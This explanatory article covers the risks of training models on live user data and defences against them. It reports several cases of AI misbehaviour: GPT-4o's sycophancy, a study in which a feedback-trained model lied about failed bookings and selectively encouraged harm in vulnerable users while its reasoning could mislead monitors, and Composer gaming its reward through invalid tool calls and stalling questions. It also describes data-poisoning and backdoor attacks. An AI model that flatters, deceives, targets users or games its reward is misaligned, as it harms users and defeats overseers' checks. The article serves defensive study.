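OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The reward combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe, and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

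A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward is

(1 − w) · quality + w · approval

where w is the weight of users' ratings. A user shows the model a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If w is zero, the frank answer wins by 0.8 to 0.7. At w = 0.2 both score 0.74, and above that training favours flattery. No single rating has to be dishonest, and the signal can be useful on average, since a thumbs-down usually means that something did go wrong.

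OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. The model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests that could block a release measured flattery. A small group of trial users also seemed to like the model, but this was weak evidence because the trial relied on ratings, preferences and usage, and a model trained to please users should do well on all three. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

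OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable and had changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which affected the model's memory of past conversations and added more recent data.

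#### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had studied this kind of training before the GPT-4o update, with more extreme results. They let a small Llama model talk to simulated users, trained it on the users' approval, and repeated the cycle. Other language models played the users. The trained model behaved differently in each of four settings:

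- When users wanted support for a harmful habit, such as drug use, it encouraged them.
- When its attempt to book a ticket failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded.
- When users were unsure whether to do something harmful, it left out the risks.
- When users asked about politics, it agreed with them, however extreme their views.

The starting model had gone through safety training and rarely did most of these things. The changes appeared within a few rounds.

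Most real users would not reward a chatbot for encouraging their addiction. So Williams and colleagues ran the first setting again with only 2% of users who would, and described those users as gullible or dependent in the background information. The model learned to encourage these users and to give everyone else proper advice, because the average reward is highest when each kind of user gets the answer they prefer. The model still learned to target vulnerable users when the background did not explicitly call them gullible.

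Harmful advice to a small group of vulnerable users is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 400 conversations would include only about eight of theirs. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% vulnerable users. When Williams and colleagues had the trained model write out its reasoning first, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a monitor that reads the reasoning could be misled too.

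Filtering the training data helped only in some settings. In the booking task, a filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

The study's main weakness is that Williams and colleagues tested no real users. They also concede that one setting, in which users enjoy the harmful action and then rate the conversation more highly, is unrealistic. The GPT-4o episode involved real users, but the behaviour was milder and OpenAI did not report that the model singled anyone out. Together, the study and the episode make a good case that user approval is unsafe as the main target for training. It is still unknown how often training on approval would lead to deliberate-looking deception in a real service.

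### Learning from what programmers keep

What people do with an answer may be a better signal than how they rate it. Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next change and suggests it. The programmer can press a key to accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

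In a simplified version of their method, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model does best if it makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The training method needs data from the current version of the model, because the calculation assumes that the model being trained also made the suggestions. Cursor therefore releases a new version, collects responses to it and trains again, repeating the cycle every one and a half to two hours.

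The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had to ignore far fewer bad ones.

Cursor later applied the idea to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026, according to the technical site Daily Dose of DS), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that a new version can appear every five hours. They favor live data mainly because a developer can simulate a computer quite well but not the person using it. A comparison on live traffic showed small but useful improvements: Composer's changes stayed in customers' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

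The training also rewarded unwanted behaviour. Composer calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command. At first Cursor discarded every example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and a hard task has a 20% chance of success. Trying the task has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so an invalid call, which earns 0, is the better choice. Cursor solved this by counting invalid calls as failures.

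In another case, part of the reward depended on the changes Composer made to the code, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead. Asking is sensible when a request is unclear, but Composer learned to put off risky changes by asking questions, and the share of conversations in which it changed any code fell sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and adjusted the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live training, because real users want their work done and will object, which in effect turns each trick into a bug report. This is plausible for Composer's tricks, which made it visibly less useful, but less convincing for faults that users do not notice or that they enjoy, such as flattery. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour, but a security hole may go unnoticed for months. A programmer may well keep insecure code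 because it runs, and the training would then count it as a success.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Live data can mislead a model even if every label is correct and nobody gives feedback. Suppose 400 out of 1,000 patients with a certain pattern of test results would die under normal care. A hospital's model raises an alarm for any patient whose risk of death is above 30%, so it flags these patients. Doctors give them extra treatment, and only 200 die. The hospital then retrains the model on its records, in which patients with this pattern have a 20% risk of death. The new version raises no alarm for them, the extra treatment stops, and 400 out of 1,000 die.

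Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated such effects in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at two American hospital groups. They varied their assumptions about how often doctors would follow the model and how much the doctors' response would help.

| What the hospital does | Effect in the simulation |
|---|---|
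| Retrains a model that predicts death, after using it | Its specificity falls by 9% to 39% after one retraining |
| Builds a model that predicts death, after using one that predicts kidney injury | Its specificity is 8% to 15% lower |
| Uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Specificity is the share of survivors for whom the model correctly raises no alarm. Vaid and colleagues compared the models at the threshold where each caught 90% of deaths, so lower specificity means more false alarms for the same number of deaths caught. The second row is perhaps the most worrying. The new model had never influenced anyone's treatment, but it performed worse because an older model had already changed the records.

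Retraining, the usual response to a fall in a model's performance, can make the model worse. A hospital may see that its model has become less accurate, assume that its patients have changed, and retrain the model on records that the model itself has altered. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that retrained models did worse than the original in every scenario. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in all cases. The size of the effect depends on how often doctors follow the model and how well the treatment works, and hospitals rarely know either in advance.

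#### When the model seems to be right

A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. If a model predicts that a patient is unlikely to survive and doctors therefore withhold an aggressive treatment, the patient may die, and the records will then show a correct prediction. Retraining on these records would make the next version more confident of the same mistake. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on such effects, uses a model that predicts death as its example of a self-fulfilling loop.

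Measured performance is a poor guide in both situations. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) points out that a model can harm patients while staying accurate, and that getting worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients may be a sign that it is helping. An operator who retrains whenever accuracy falls could therefore replace a useful model and keep a harmful one.

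#### Labels that never arrive

A model's decisions can also determine which labels exist. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates a model that advises doctors not to order a laboratory test when it is confident of the result. If doctors always follow the advice, the hospital never learns those results. The remaining labels come only from patients the model was unsure about, and may be a poor sample for measuring its performance or retraining it.

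The fraud classifier has the same problem with blocked payments, and customers' reactions can make it worse. If the classifier wrongly blocks nearly all payments from one small country, honest customers there may switch to another card, so each new training set contains fewer payments from that country. *When Predictions Shape Reality* calls this a sampling feedback loop and notes that in extreme cases a group can disappear from the training data.

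### Training on a model's own output

A language model's log includes text that the model wrote. If a provider trains each new version on the previous version's answers, the quality and variety of the output can decline, which is called model collapse. ACP Internist mentions it in a report on a journal editorial that compared language models trained on their own output to the declining hospital models.

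When a model is trained on answers from an earlier version, rare behaviors disappear first. Suppose one answer in 1,000 uses a rare but correct technique, and the provider trains the next version on 1,000 randomly chosen answers. The chance that none of them contains the technique is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If none does, a version that has learned only from those answers will never use the technique, and neither will any version trained on its output. Chance can also make the technique more common in one generation, but it can't bring the technique back once it is gone.

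Even a simple bell curve narrows when we repeatedly re-estimate it from its own samples. Suppose we estimate its average and variance from 100 points, draw 100 new points from the estimated curve, and repeat. A sample's average lies slightly closer to the sample's own points than the true average does, so each new variance is, on average, 99% of the previous one. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original.

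This assumes that each generation learns only from the previous one's output. If half of the points in every round come from the original curve, the expected variance falls by only about 1% and then stays there, because the original points restore the variance lost in copying. In the other example, a provider that kept its original training data would still have examples of the rare technique. Collapse is therefore a serious risk for a provider that replaces its old data with model output, but the risk is much smaller if it adds the output to the old data.

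When a model learns from live logs, people's reactions help decide which of its answers the provider keeps for training. A model can improve by training on code it wrote itself if programmers accepted that code and it passed its tests. But if users prefer flattering answers, each round of training data will contain more flattery than the last.

Original data also gets old. Providers retrain a model to teach it about developments such as a new law or a new type of fraud, which the original data does not cover. They need recent text written by people for that, and this text becomes harder to identify as more people write with a language model's help.

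## Checking live data before a model learns from it

An operator that retrains on live data can first run each batch through a series of checks. Suppose the payment company wants to retrain its fraud classifier on 50,000 gift-card payments from the past week. Unknown to the company, a fraud ring made 300 of them with its own cards. Nobody will dispute these payments, so the company will label them "honest", and the ring hopes the next version will approve similar payments made with stolen cards.

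### Holding the batch and recording its origin

The company first puts the batch in quarantine, a store that the training software cannot read. This prevents an attacker from changing the model within hours and gives disputes time to arrive. If disputes take six weeks, a label of "honest" after one week means little. But the classifier then learns about new types of fraud six weeks late, and waiting does not expose the ring, because no dispute will come.

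The company also records where each payment came from, which version of the model handled it, and who supplied its label. NSA's joint guidance *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends a signed ledger that people can add to but not edit. If the ledger fails its security check before a training run, the operator should abort the run and audit the data. This protects against tampering inside the company, but not against the ring, whose payments arrive through the normal channel and are recorded accurately. If the company later discovers the ring, it can use the records to find all 300 payments and every model version trained on them.

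### Removing personal data and suspicious examples

Models can memorise parts of their training data and repeat them to strangers, so the company removes personal details. NCSC lists several techniques, including masking values, merging records into totals, and pseudonymisation, which replaces identifying details with a code and keeps the key elsewhere. Pseudonymisation suits this purpose because the company can still trace a payment to its account. No technique catches every identifying detail, since a prompt about the only heart surgeon in a small town identifies a person without naming them. Removing personal data also does not protect against poisoning.

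Filters then look for suspicious examples. Simple ones remove duplicates, impossible values or abusive language. For language models, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, examine how each example would change the model. They compute its gradient, the direction in which training on the example would push the parameters of the model's last layer, and break it down into its 16 strongest independent components. If these have strengths σ₁ to σ₁₆, the score is

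score = −Σ p_j · ln(p_j) / ln(16), where p_j = σ_j / Σσ

The score is near 0 if one component dominates and 1 if all are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues argue that a poisoned example trains the model on both the normal task and the response to a trigger, which spreads the example's gradient over more components.

Tests of the filter used Llama-2-7B, four question-answering datasets and four known attacks, with 10% of the examples poisoned each time. The filter caught every poisoned example, and none of the retrained models showed the backdoor. But on one dataset, WebQA, 42% to 46% of the examples it discarded were clean. An older filter, GraCeFul, discarded no clean examples from WebQA and missed about 11% of the poisoned ones, but the backdoor still failed. Perfect detection may therefore not always be worth the lost data. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, checking a million examples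 would take 6 to 14 hours on one machine.

All four attacks taught the model to add the same misleading link to its answers, so the perfect result may not hold for attacks with subtler aims. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a poisoning attack that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including paraphrasing every example with another model. It reports that even a defender who knows exactly how the poison was placed cannot filter it out, and recommends also inspecting the model's internals and auditing the model after training.

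A filter that rejects unusual data may also remove the new behaviour that the company wants the classifier to learn. NCSC says people will probably need to review the rejected data regularly. The ring's payments are ordinary purchases, so a filter is unlikely to reject them.

### Limiting what one account can contribute

A limit per account stops one customer from dominating a batch. With at most five payments per card, the ring needs 60 cards to contribute 300 payments. In general, the attacker's cost is

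cost = (poisoned examples / limit per account) × price of an account

Suppose an attacker wants to contribute 250 examples, the number of documents that planted a simple backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. If accounts cost €2 each and each can contribute at most ten examples, the attacker pays €50. Lowering the limit to one example raises the cost to €500, but it also discards nine-tenths of the data from honest customers who would have contributed ten.

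When accounts are this cheap, no reasonable limit gives much protection. The operator can instead apply the limit to something more expensive, such as a verified business or a group of linked accounts. If each verified business costs the attacker €200 to set up, the same 250 examples cost €5,000 with a limit of ten examples per business. But strict verification excludes many new customers, and theirs may be the behaviour that has changed.

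Limits work better against attacks that depend on the attacker's share of the data, such as shifting an average, than against backdoors.

### Getting labels from trusted people

Next, the company has its own investigators label a sample instead of relying on customers. For a language model, trained staff can judge whether an answer is correct as well as whether it is pleasant. Using staff protects against false ratings and, if they have good instructions, against flattery. It does not help when the attacker's examples have correct labels, as with the spam messages that contained the word "invoice". The ring paid for its 300 gift cards, so an investigator would correctly label those payments as honest.

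Investigators also cannot label outcomes that never happened. To learn about blocked payments, the company can let a small random share of them through. Suppose it would normally block 6,600 payments a day, a quarter of them fraudulent, and instead approves one in 100 of these. It then learns the outcomes of 66 payments a day, including about 16 frauds. In training, it gives each of the 66 payments a weight of 100 so that together they represent all 6,600. This weakens the feedback loop at a known cost in fraud losses. A hospital cannot withhold treatment from random patients in the same way.

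### Reject on negative impact

The checks so far mostly look at the data. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, proposed testing what the data does to a model. Their method, reject on negative impact, works as follows for each new email:

1. Draw 20 emails for training and 50 for testing from a trusted pool.
2. Train one spam filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
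3. Count how many more test emails the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this with five random draws, and reject the new email if the average damage is too large.

They tried this on attack emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words, a much broader version of the "invoice" attack. Each attack email made the filter misjudge an average of at least 6.8 more legitimate emails, while none of 120 ordinary spam emails caused more than 4.4 additional errors of this kind. A threshold between these values therefore caught every attack email without a false alarm.

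The method needs ten training runs per candidate, or 500,000 for the 50,000 payments. The training sets also have to be small, because adding one email to 20 others can have a visible effect, but adding one to a million usually doesn't. With a large model, the operator can test a whole batch by training once with it and once without. If the batch lowers accuracy on trusted data, the operator drops it, or splits it in half and tests each half. Finding one harmful block among 1,024 takes ten rounds of halving, and each round needs more training.

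The method failed against emails designed to make the filter block one particular future message, such as a competitor's bid, because the damage did not show up on other emails. Narrow backdoors are hard to detect for the same reason. Usually none of the trusted queries will contain the trigger, and even if one in 10,000 does, a backdoor that always works lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The ring's payments may also pass the check if the trusted data includes few gift-card purchases.

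Concept drift can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the trusted data comes from the weeks of the gift-card promotion, when nearly all such purchases were honest. A batch that correctly labels later purchases as fraud will lower the model's accuracy on this old data, so the company will reject a batch it needs. To avoid this, the company also has to update the trusted data with fresh labels.

### Tests, a limited release and rollback

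If the batch passes, the company trains a full candidate version and tests it on data that attackers cannot alter. Staff collect this data separately, check its labels and restrict who can change it. These tests can catch a general loss of accuracy, forgotten skills, or harm to a particular group, but only if someone measures for them. OpenAI, for example, had not measured flattery in GPT-4o.

The candidate then scores every payment alongside the old version, but at first only the old version's decisions take effect. If the two disagree on 0.5% of a million payments a day, that leaves 5,000 cases, and investigators can check a sample. This may be the company's best chance to catch the ring, because a group of risky gift-card payments that only the new version would approve should stand out.

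A silent comparison does not show how people react to the new version, so the company next uses the new version for 1% of real traffic. A fault that affects one in every 1,000 payments then affects about ten payments a day, instead of the 1,000 a day it would affect at full traffic. The trial can still miss a backdoor if nobody uses its trigger during the trial, or a feedback loop that takes months to develop.

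Rollback limits how long a fault lasts, but it cannot undo harm already done. The company must also delete the bad data from its training store, or the next retraining will bring the fault back. If the company discovers the ring only after a year, it may have no recent clean version to restore. It then has to retrain without the ring's payments, which it can identify from its records of origin.

### Deep partition aggregation

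All these checks can miss poisoned examples. Deep partition aggregation (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the damage from missed examples. It splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed calculation on each example decides which part it joins, so adding one example does not move any others and can change at most one model's vote.

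If the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, each changed vote narrows the gap by at most two. The result is therefore safe from about

(n₁ − n₂) / 2

added or removed examples. If 240 models split 150 to 90, this is 30. Thirty changed votes would produce a tie at 120, so the exact guarantee is 30 if the original winner also wins ties and 29 if it does not. Altering an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, so it uses up two.

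The guarantee holds no matter how the poisoned examples are designed. It also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. The last column below shows how many training examples an attacker could add or remove while the models still classify at least half of the test images correctly.

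| Dataset | Models | Accuracy | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

More models allow a larger guarantee in principle, but on the traffic signs and CIFAR-10 the individual models became so inaccurate that the guarantee shrank.

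*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) reports results on a harder task, sorting 1.28 million small ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. A single model was right 52.5% of the time, three voting models 35.9%, and 16 voting models 18.3%. Three models can guarantee safety from at most one poisoned image, even when they all agree, and using them lowered accuracy by 16.6 percentage points. Training all 16 models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single model, because their networks were narrower, but they took about six to eight times as long to answer.

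To estimate roughly how many models an operator has enough data to train, Wang and Feizi suggest dividing the amount of data by the amount one accurate model needs. If the fraud classifier needs 100,000 payments, 240 models need 24 million, which the company receives in less than a month. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, though, each model's training data would include only about 200 frauds. Even a unanimous vote of 240 models guarantees safety from only about 120 poisoned payments, and the ring has contributed 300.

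Wang and Feizi found that, in practice, voting withstood simple backdoors with many more poisoned images than its guarantee covers. Much better guarantees may require models that learn from less data. If the central conjecture of *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, deep partition aggregation with the most data-efficient models is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

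Much less accuracy is lost if the operator trusts the inputs and doubts only the labels. Every model can then learn from all the images, and only the labels have to be split. With 1,000 models, Levine and Feizi's version for this case was 89.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, and its predictions for half of the test images withstood 392 false labels. Operators can rarely trust the inputs in live data, because outsiders write the queries too. Wang and Feizi also mention a variant that trains models on data from different periods, which protects against attacks that started recently or were short.

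### Voting with language models

Changing one token in a language model's answer can affect all the later ones. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore have the models vote on each token before generating the next. They calculate how many training examples an attacker must change to alter an answer at all, and how many to produce a particular harmful answer, which is usually harder.

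In the largest experiment, 500 copies of a model with one billion parameters each trained on a separate share of 50,000 examples of software tool use. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the copies' vote select a different tool. The models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without this training. But on one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the copies in parallel would restore the speed, though the operator would still have to pay for all 500.

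The guarantee is much weaker for free text. Ghitu and Wicker also trained groups of 20 models on people's preferences between answers. With one poisoned example, the basic voting method guaranteed that about the first six tokens of an answer would stay the same. With nine, it guaranteed less than one token on average. Voting did better against a real attack that poisoned 10% of the preferences. The attack's success rate stayed below 6% in every test, compared with up to 49% against a single model.

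These models had one to four billion parameters. The guarantee covers only the data used to adjust a finished model, not the original training data. Running even 20 copies of a large commercial model would make each answer about 20 times as expensive, so this defence is not yet practical.

### Official advice and rules

NCSC advises operators to treat every update as a new model because retraining can change a model's answers considerably, "particularly on the edges of the old model's competence". An automatic process should release an update only if the update meets set performance targets. A person should investigate if the model or its data differs too much from the previous or the original version. The comparison with the original matters because an attacker may change the model in steps too small to look suspicious from one version to the next. NCSC allows lighter testing for updates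 that affect only one copy of the model, such as the one on a user's phone.

NSA and its partners recommend validating new data and user feedback whenever they enter a model, and cleaning the data before every training run. They also recommend combining several models, for much the same reason as in deep partition aggregation. Their advice to outnumber a few poisoned examples with clean data, so that the model "forgets" them, is more doubtful. Adding clean data should help against an attack that shifts an average, but it did little against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested.

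Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. Developers must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. The rule takes effect at the same time as the Act's other high-risk requirements and sets no numerical limit. Under Article 43, changes that the developer planned and documented at the first official assessment do not require a new assessment.

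The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar scheme for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, their risks, and how it will collect data, retrain the model and test each update. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. An advantage is that the manufacturer has to choose its tests before it sees the results. But the scheme does not by itself solve the problem of altered records, because a retrained hospital model could pass every agreed accuracy test if the test records reflect treatment that the old model influenced.

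### Using live data only to find failures

An operator can also avoid training on its logs. It can instead use alarms, complaints and labelled samples to find where the model fails, then collect clean data for those cases. For example, if a language model gives poor answers about a new law, staff can write their own questions and have lawyers answer them.

The payment company cannot invent realistic fraud so easily, but it can verify a random sample of 2,000 gift-card payments with the card issuers and train the model only on those payments. On average, the sample would contain 12 of the ring's 300 payments. At five minutes each, the checks would take one person about four weeks.

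This method gives outsiders far less influence over the training data, but it is slower and corrects only the failures that somebody notices. Attackers can still distract the operator from one area by causing failures in another. Cursor could not release a new version of Tab every two hours this way. Learning directly from live data seems a reasonable risk for Tab, since a bad suggestion usually wastes only a moment of a programmer's time. The case for separately verified data is stronger for the fraud classifier, because criminals can profit from the errors they introduce into it.
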